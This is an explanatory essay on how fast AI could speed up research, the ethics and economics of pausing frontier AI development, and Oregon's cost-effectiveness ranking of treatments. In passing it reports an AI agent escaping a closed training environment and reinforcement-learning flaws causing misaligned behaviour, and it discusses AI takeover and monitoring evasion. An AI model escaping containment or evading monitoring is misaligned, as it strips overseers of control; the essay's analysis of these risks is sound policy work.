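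Their conservative projection begins when AI's total research effort matches that of all human researchers. It assumes training runs have stopped growing, algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the hardware for running models doubles each year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, which multiplies it about ten million times in a decade. (A later passage in the paper gives ten billion for this case, but the table and the calculations use ten million.) In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress in ten years, though solving the equation exactly gives about 280.

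### When experiments set the pace

The equation so far treats research as pure thinking. Someone also has to grow the cells, build the prototype and run the trial. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort in two:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

C is cognitive labour, and P is physical labour and equipment. The exponent 0.7 is roughly the share of US research spending that pays for labour. If P doesn't grow, C has to grow much more to compensate. The paper rounds its earlier requirement up to 1,000 times, then multiplies that by ten to get 10,000. An exact solution with steady growth gives about 80,000, still less than a hundredth of the conservative projection. If cognitive labour grew ten million times, the equation would give about 170 years of progress in a decade, even with no growth in physical labour or equipment.

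That conclusion depends on the form of the equation, which assumes that enough thinking can always replace experiments (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Jones and Tonetti think the elasticity between tasks in the whole economy is well below 1. If it were one half in research, unlimited thinking with a fixed stock of laboratories would raise research effort only 3.3-fold, and a decade would bring about 18 years of progress. To fit a century of progress into that decade, the world would have to nearly double its laboratories, instruments and technicians every year. The main forecast therefore depends on how well AI researchers can substitute for experiments, which nobody has measured.

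A note in the paper describes a related problem raised by the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would start with the tasks that many of them can do at once. Eventually most of the remaining work would consist of experiments that have to follow one another, and extra researchers would be nearly useless. Trammell's version replaces the power of S with the logarithm of S. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times faster than now by the end of the decade, even ignoring fishing out. If effort grows steadily until then, progress averages about seven times its current speed, or 70 years of progress in ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

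One of the paper's three replies to worries about bottlenecks is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. But the average can mislead, because a field that becomes extremely productive often shrinks as a share of the economy, as the paper acknowledges in a note. Farming became vastly more efficient during the 20th century and now produces less than 1% of US GDP. A century of progress in mathematics would also not feel like a century of progress to someone waiting for a cancer drug.

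Another reply is that AI could get far more from each experiment. It would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choose the best experiments and analyse the results. AI could also search old data, replace some tests with simulations and eventually control robots that run the rest. This reply is persuasive for materials, where simulations can rule out thousands of candidates, but weaker for vaccines, because a trial still has to wait for volunteers to catch the disease.

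The last reply is that AI researchers could do things no person can, such as master many fields at once and spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem. These abilities would improve their thinking but wouldn't supply a missing measurement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. That seems too confident given how much depends on the elasticity. But their case for preparing early would hold even if progress were much slower. Thirty years of progress in ten would be too fast for a treaty that takes a decade to negotiate.

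### Has compression begun?

AI has clearly sped up research in mathematics. The evidence is mixed for AI research, the field most likely to speed up all the others. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the whole process of AI research and development, though AI had automated some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

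Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. But he also said full recursive self-improvement was still far away, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). AI agents now control some of the laboratory's compute and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model, though the company hasn't disclosed how much.

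These statements can all be true, because AI may help with many steps of building a model without making the whole process much faster, particularly if experiments have to wait for chips. Companies also have reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview. Neither source has a measurement that settles how much faster the work is going.

OpenAI reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, but progress can increase by much less than effort. If an agent's workday were worth a researcher's, total effort would be 4.1 times the human effort alone, and the idea production function implies that research would go nearly three times faster. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such usage figures, but thinks the agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research. It also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks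 that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Whether AI research will eventually speed itself up depends on how much AI software improves when research effort doubles. If its performance at least doubles, each improvement makes a larger one possible; otherwise the gains fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a self-sustaining loop is about as likely as not. Genewein and colleagues point out that natural systems with this kind of accelerating growth usually slow down well before growth becomes infinite, giving an S-shaped curve. Because nobody knows when AI research would slow down, they recommend tracking how much of the work AI has automated.

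Experts interpret AI laboratories' current use of AI very differently. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers see the current use as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing tools.

Forecasts of the timing vary just as much. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

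The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation.

Patel's argument depends on how well the comparison with mathematics holds. A computer can check a proof within hours, but AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. That favours a longer timeline, although AI research should still speed up before most sciences because it needs no patients or growing seasons. For anyone deciding whether to prepare, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because even on Erdil's estimate there is a one-in-five chance that only about two years remain.

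### Ten grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenge" for a development whose handling strongly affects how well the future goes. They list ten, including some that are mainly opportunities:

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with goals of their own take control from people |
| Destructive technologies | Someone releases an engineered pathogen or a swarm of tiny armed drones |
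| Concentration of power | A ruler with a loyal robot army no longer needs human supporters |
| Lock-in of values | A regime copies its ideology unchanged into generations of AI officials |
| Digital minds | Society has to decide whether AI systems can suffer or hold rights |
| Space governance | One country or company takes most of the resources beyond Earth |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that skip safety checks outgrow more careful ones |
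| Damage to public reasoning | Persuasive AI spreads falsehoods, or people stop listening to good arguments |
| Abundance | Societies become much richer and have to share the gains |
| Unknown unknowns | A discovery changes how people see all the other challenges |

Amodei ranked problems by how much solving them would improve human life, and the Genesis Mission favoured problems that suited its laboratories. This list mostly contains decisions that people could get badly wrong. People can't work on all of them at once, so the paper offers a way to identify which need attention first.

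### When a problem can wait

Many people who expect superintelligent AI think the only problem that needs work now is alignment, which means making sure the AI does what people want. They reason that a misaligned AI will take over, making the other challenges irrelevant, while an aligned AI can solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems can wait. If AI will soon find drug candidates much faster than people can, years of searching by hand now will make little difference later. But they identify several situations in which waiting is a mistake:

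1. **The challenge arrives early.** A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a government before anyone has superintelligent AI to prevent it. The group might then control the superintelligence too.
2. **The opportunity to act closes early.** AI researchers can now influence companies by refusing to work for them. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.
3. **People are setting precedents now.** Governments are already working out norms for autonomous weapons, which may affect how many drones armies build later.
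4. **Preparation takes a long time.** Treaties can take years to negotiate, and people in senior positions often stay there for years.
5. **Agreement is easier before anyone knows who will win.** The United States and China might both promise to share power and wealth if they develop superintelligence first. The winner would have little reason to make that promise afterwards.

A simple calculation explains the last point. Suppose each country values a share of the world's future resources at the square root of that share, so that each extra portion matters less than the one before. A guaranteed 20% is then worth 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. Before the race ends, a weaker country with a 20% chance of winning would therefore prefer the guarantee. Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, would also prefer a guaranteed 80%, worth 0.89, to its chance of everything,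 worth 0.8. Once the rival has won, keeping the agreement would mean giving up a value of 1 for 0.89. It would then need some reason to keep its word, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

Early work can also let AI help sooner. Government officials may need secure access to the best models, training in how to use them, and reasons to trust their advice. If a crisis lasts only a few months, officials who spend those months on procurement rules will get no help from AI.

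The rule identifies when work is worth most, but not how much is at stake. A small problem with a deadline next year could pass it while a huge one fails. The rule therefore works best after someone has judged a problem important, as MacAskill and Moorhouse did when they drew up their list.

### Space resources and engineered pathogens

The rule gives different reasons to act early on two of the challenges:

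| Reason to act early | Resources in space | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives before advanced AI can help | Probably not | Quite possibly |
| Opportunity closes early | Yes, once someone holds the best sites | Yes, once a pathogen is spreading |
| Precedents are being set | Yes | To some extent |
| Preparation takes long | Yes, because of negotiations | Yes, because of manufacturing |
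| Easier before the winner is known | Yes | Makes little difference |

Waiting to decide how to share what industries in space produce is risky, even though large ones are probably still far off and superintelligent AI could help with the decision. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a country that built industry in space first could eventually outproduce everyone else without attacking anyone, and by then it would be too late to ask it to share.

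Lawyers and diplomats are already setting precedents for ownership in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory there, but it doesn't clearly settle who owns the material a company mines. A 2015 US law lets Americans own what they extract. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027 and noted that the last significant one had survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

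They suggest rules that would take effect only under certain conditions, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They would also require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. The decision about who gets which asteroid or star could wait until the world had discussed it with better advice, but only if there were an agreement now to stop anyone from taking them before then.

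The United States already has a large lead in launching spacecraft, which weakens the argument that nobody knows who will win. American companies that expect to profit from mining have less reason to accept limits than they would have had 20 years ago, and they may have even less in another 10 years.

Pathogens are more urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that cheaper gene synthesis and AI advice will let less skilled people make diseases that spread faster and are more lethal than natural ones. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and may not need superintelligent AI. They recommend systems to detect new pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills airborne germs in occupied rooms.

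The rule is more useful when applied to each part of the problem. Designing a vaccine against a pathogen nobody has seen can wait, because researchers need to identify the pathogen first, and Moderna took only two days to design its COVID-19 vaccine, without today's AI. Work on protective equipment needs to start now, because a factory that makes ten million masks a month would take almost three years to supply one reusable mask to everyone in the United States. Better designs might shorten that, but only if the factories already existed.

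If a government could work on only one of the two, it should choose pathogens over space, because the harm could come sooner and the preparations would also help against natural pandemics. But the work on space is mostly negotiation and costs very little, so a few specialists could do it without reducing the supply of masks or lamps.

### Early rules can be bad rules

A precedent that lasts 60 years is valuable only if it is a good one. Negotiators in 2027 will know little about what industry in space will look like, and the countries and companies already active there will have the most influence over the text. An early treaty might give permanent rights to whoever lands first, which MacAskill and Moorhouse want to avoid. Early rules can also outlast their purpose, as India's guaranteed price for rice did.

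Rules can also fail by being too ambitious too soon. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of humanity and called for an international system to manage them. Fewer than 20 countries joined, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

An expiry date would make a poor rule easier to replace. But if the rule expires after one country has won the race, that country can dictate the next version, and the benefit of agreeing early is lost. It may be better to make only the procedure permanent. A treaty could permanently bar countries from claiming resources without the consent of others, while leaving the size of each share open to review.

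MacAskill and Moorhouse are cautious about the problems they understand least. They think some rights for digital minds could prevent great harm, but warn that others might make it easier for AI systems to take over, so for now they recommend research into which rights would be desirable. They also favour measures that would help with many problems at once, such as better forecasting, because few people in 1925 could have predicted nuclear weapons or the internet.

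Another objection is that AI will speed up the slow steps too. AI negotiators might need only days to find a deal acceptable to both sides, and simulations might test a law before a parliament passes it. The paper predicts some of this. It would weaken the case for starting everything early, but parliaments would still have to vote and governments to trust one another. Voters might reasonably refuse to let AI settle such questions for them in a week.

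Some diplomats should probably keep working on space law, though people who work on alignment may reply that this takes effort from the problem that matters most. If there were a 30% chance that AI takes over and makes every other preparation pointless, the expected value of the other work would fall by 30%, which is a reason to do somewhat less of it. Working only on alignment would be justified only if an extra person did more good there than on any other challenge. That is unlikely to hold for a diplomat who has spent 20 years on space treaties.

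Preparations also differ in how much money they waste if they turn out to be unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of the preparation is cheap, which is true of a treaty clause or a training course for officials. Stockpiles and factories cost far more, so they are easier to justify when, like defences against pathogens, they would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

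## How fast to go: Anthropic's six-week delay and the cost of waiting

Besides preparing early, one way to cope with very fast progress is to slow it down. On 30 November 2026, the head of Anthropic announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

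Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei would postpone the training further if necessary.

Much of the company's work continues. Its current models stay on the market, and it has moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using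 it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, put these measures into its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
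|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay results in a net delay of a few days, largely because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and looking for better methods, so the January run should start from a better position than a November run would have. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the net delay.

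Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers keep working with the best older model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time.

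All these figures depend on one uncertain model and leave out what the company does with the time. Six weeks of work on security could matter more than three days of delay, because someone who steals the weights can ignore every later pause. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gives up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

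### OpenAI's yardstick

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want deliberate choices about where it leads. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen if a company broke it.

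OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Its chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If p is always one eighth, the perplexity is 8, which is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely pieces of text. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that companies agree not to go below.

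Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks:

1. **It misses later training.** After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. This can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A Chinese news report on the essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general index of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
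2. **It is easy to game.** A company can change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
3. **It could make training riskier.** Companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

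Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on the size of this gap. Ivanov looked at reasoning models that anyone can download and found that, among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would work harder on the parts the limit doesn't cover. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still think such a limit would be useful as part of a larger set of rules.

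### Deaths on both sides

All these proposals assume that going slower has some value. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay, gives reasons for both speed and caution. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, but he also argues that building AI too fast is reckless.

The case for speed starts with how many people die, about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even half right, every year of delay means that millions of people die who would otherwise have lived to be treated. Delay can also be expensive. Starting the Green Revolution ten years later would have cost developing countries an estimated $83 trillion.

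The case for caution is that some mistakes are permanent. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. An unnecessary delay can be ended, although that would not bring back the people who died in the meantime.

It is possible to compare the two in the same units. Suppose advanced AI could eventually prevent half of all deaths. A year's delay then costs 31 million lives. The world has 8.2 billion people, so the delay pays for itself in lives if it lowers the chance of universal death by:

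31 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

The answer changes with the share of deaths that AI could prevent, and much more with who counts:

| Who counts | Share of deaths AI could prevent | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 10% | 0.08 |
| People alive now | 50% | 0.38 |
| People alive now | 100% | 0.76 |
| People alive now, plus 100 future people for each of them | 50% | 0.004 |

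At a 50% share, a three-day delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about one in 32,000, counting only people alive now. That is a small reduction, but a delay that short may not lower the risk at all unless someone uses the time well.

The calculation is crude. If drug candidates are already waiting for trials, a year's delay in AI may hold up treatments by much less than a year, so waiting would lead to fewer deaths than the calculation assumes. It also counts all deaths equally. Most people who die are old, and curing one disease might give them ten more years, whereas if everyone died, they would lose about 40 years each on average. Counted in years of life, the break-even at a 50% share falls to about 0.09 points. But if AI also stopped people from ageing, someone who died the year before would lose as many years as anyone else, and the break-even would go back up to about 0.4.

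Delay can also add risk. If something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and advanced AI would remove that danger, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by a further 0.1 percentage points to make up for this.

### Bostrom's two answers

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that people could eventually settle the roughly ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, with ten billion people around each. By his rough estimate, each second of delay in settling them would lose about 100 trillion potential lives.

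Bostrom concluded that this argument favors caution over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, lowering the risk by one in a billion would justify waiting a year. For someone who counts future people this way, the 62 million deaths a year hardly affect the decision, and the main reason not to wait is the danger of another catastrophe in the meantime.

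Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. He assumes that people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it would give people more years on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%:

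1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful question is how long to wait if waiting makes AI safer. We can estimate this from Bostrom's two life expectancies by assuming that everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. Under these assumptions, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. At 20% it is eight months, and at 5% there should be no delay.

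These results depend heavily on the death rate. A one-in-40 chance of dying each year matches an average of 40 remaining years, but the actual death rate is only 0.76% a year because most people are young and their deaths are decades away. At that rate, a short wait is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 6%, so a 10% risk would justify some delay instead of none.

Bostrom also considers counting later years for less, and giving extra weight to the sick and the old because they are worse off. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", so developers would reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Safety researchers can learn more from a real system than from guesses about a future one. Anthropic's 14-day wait follows this pattern, though it is very short. The six-week delay comes before training, when there is no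 new model to study. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones, the economist who models weak links, considered the question in terms of income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Without AI there is no growth and no risk. Society has to decide how many years to run AI before switching it off for good.

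As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 here. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six years of consumption. How quickly that rises to ten depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value:

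| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

When γ is 1, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth, but when γ is 2, it stops after less than five years. Economists often use values of 2 or more, and at those values growth alone is a weak reason to take large risks.

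Medical advances that lengthen lives are a much stronger reason to go fast than GDP growth. Jones finds that if AI also doubled life expectancy, even a society with a high γ might accept a risk of roughly 25% or more. Extra consumption is worth less to people the more they already have, but extra years of life may not lose value in the same way.

We can't use this simple version to decide how long a company should delay, because it leaves out any safety gained by waiting. In later work, Jones estimates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified even if we give no weight to future generations. Safety research on that scale might lower the risk without delaying any cures.

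### Same facts, different choices

Two people could accept every number so far and still disagree about whether to wait. Suppose they both believe that AI could prevent half of all deaths and that waiting a year would cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive now would go ahead, because the delay saves 8.2 million lives on average but loses 31 million that AI could have saved. Someone who also counts 100 future people for each person alive would wait, because the delay then saves about 830 million lives on average. More research on AI safety can't settle this, because they disagree about whether to count future people.

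Age divides people in a similar way. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old about 0.1%. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by 2.5 percentage points for the 80-year-old to gain from it, but by only 0.05 points for the 20-year-old.

Some people also reject adding up lives at all. They may think it is worse for a company to expose billions of people to a danger they never agreed to than to be slow in finding a cure. Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse risky surgery. Someone with a fatal illness might reply that they never agreed to the delay either.

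Many disputes about pacing are still about facts, above all how much safer a year's delay would make things. Lifland expects it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Amodei thinks the right choices can make it very small and doesn't mention needing that long. On Lifland's view, a six-week delay is far too short even for someone who considers only people alive today.

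### Who else would slow down

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. The question didn't mention cures, so the answers don't show how many people would accept later cures in exchange for lower risk. Some may also have answered "too fast" because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills.

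Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Anthropic. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Critics such as the magazine Reason argue that its definitions are broad enough to cover AI that people already use. Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

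The usual objection to slowing one company or country is that the others will keep going. A leader can delay the most advanced AI only by about the length of its lead. If Anthropic were two months ahead and stopped for a year, a rival would catch up after two months, and the other ten months would mostly change who was ahead. Amodei notes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

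A commenter on StanislavKrym's post framed this as a bet. If things have an 80% chance of going well when a careful company gets there first, but 60% when another company does, the careful company makes everyone less safe by dropping out. This holds only if its rivals are less careful and its own progress doesn't make them hurry. The argument is also convenient for every company in the race, because each can consider itself the careful one.

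Leakage also weakens the case against delay. If a rival takes over the work, the cures arrive at about the same time, so a delay by one company causes few extra deaths and adds little safety. The large estimates of both effects apply only when everyone slows down together.

Delays can also spread. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety measures to attract staff and customers, and Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped from a closed training environment. But OpenAI complained of a "real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had made a similar point in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describing the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone and asking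 the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI.

Amodei would rather slow China down than wait for it to agree. He favours tighter controls on chip exports alongside talks on safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the American lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. The lead is not long enough for the delay that the AI Futures Project proposed in July, which would hold off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and could prevent half of all deaths. Counting only people alive now, the ten-year delay would have to cut the chance of universal death by about 3.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost, or roughly a fifth of a 20% risk.

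No country could achieve such a delay alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Because neither government trusts the other, much of the plan concerns verification. A treaty would prevent leakage only if each side could detect large hidden training runs, and it would have to keep working as better methods reduced the number of chips needed to build the same model.

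## Oregon and Copenhagen: two attempts to rank problems by cost-effectiveness

Two people who agree on the risks of AI can still disagree about whether to wait, because they value different things. Disputes like this are much older than AI, and people have often tried to settle them by calculating how much good each option does per dollar. Oregon did this for medical treatments starting in 1989, and a panel of economists in Copenhagen did it for global problems in 2004.

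### Oregon's formula

Medicaid is the public insurance programme for poor Americans, and each state runs its own version. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for certain transplants so it could spend more on prenatal care. That December, seven-year-old Coby Howard died after the state stopped covering the bone marrow transplant he needed. As Perry and Hotze (2011) recount in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, the case shocked the state. But John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued that thousands of poor people lacked even basic care.

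The law Kitzhaber championed in 1989 aimed to insure everyone below the federal poverty level and pay for fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four members of the public would rank the treatments. The legislature would then decide how far down the list to pay, but could not reorder it. Kitzhaber describes this as a firewall in *The Oregon Health Plan*.

The commission gave each treatment a score, with the lowest scores ranked first:

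score = cost / (net benefit × duration)

Net benefit is the improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for good health. Doctors estimated how patients would be doing five years later with and without treatment. In a telephone survey, 1,001 residents rated how bad it would be to live with each of 29 symptoms and limitations. Multiplying the benefit by the number of years it lasts gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

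Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces a 1992 congressional evaluation that gives the example of surgery for chronic ear infections, which cost $1,500 and improved quality of life by 0.241 for 69 years. That is 16.6 QALYs at about $90 each, which is very good value.

### Tooth caps beside emergency surgery

The commission published its first list in May 1990, with almost 1,700 pairs of conditions and treatments. In 1991 the physician David Hadorn printed the figures for some of its strangest neighbours in the medical journal JAMA:

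| Rank | Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 | Cap for a damaged tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 117.6 |
| 372 | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 117.8 |
| 376 | Splint for a jaw disorder | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | 122.2 |
| 377 | Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 122.5 |

(Some scores differ slightly from what the formula gives, because the table rounds the benefits.)

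An ectopic pregnancy grows outside the womb and can kill the woman. For the price of one operation to treat it, Oregon could cap 105 teeth. The woman gains about 34 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and the 105 dental patients gain about a third of a QALY each, or about 34 in total. The formula therefore ranks the two treatments about equally, although few people would let a woman die to fix 105 teeth.

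Other rankings looked just as odd. Maynard (1998) notes in *Our Certain Fate* that treatment for thumb-sucking ranked above treatment for AIDS. DiPrete and Coffman write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the result conflicted with the judgment of every commissioner, doctor or not. The commission withdrew the list after widespread criticism.

Bad data caused some of the trouble. Maynard points out that the commission used standard charges instead of true costs and ignored the later expenses that a treatment avoids. AI could now help collect much better figures for every treatment. Better figures would change the number of teeth weighed against one life from 105, but the ranking would still have to compare teeth with lives.

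Hadorn blamed a deeper conflict with the "rule of rescue", the strong sense that we must save an identifiable person from imminent death whatever the cost. The ethicist Albert Jonsen, who coined the term in 1986, called this moral impulse significant but worried that it could become a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational" (quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue in its approach to highly specialised technologies?*).

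In *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, Baron and Ubel (2001) tested whether the objections come partly from inattention to cost. They asked 70 people to rate 16 treatments, taking price into account, and then showed each person a list built from that person's own ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change their list, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. Participants seem to have paid more attention to cost when rating the treatments than when reviewing the list. But the correlation was only 0.11, so this probably explains only a small part of the reaction in Oregon.

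If people simply overlook costs, a government should defend its list and explain it better. If they really think rescue matters more than many small benefits, it should change the list. Britain's NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, met public anger when it rejected expensive cancer drugs. In 2009 it relaxed its cost-effectiveness limit for treatments that extend the lives of dying patients, as described in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*.

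### Community values and the disability objection

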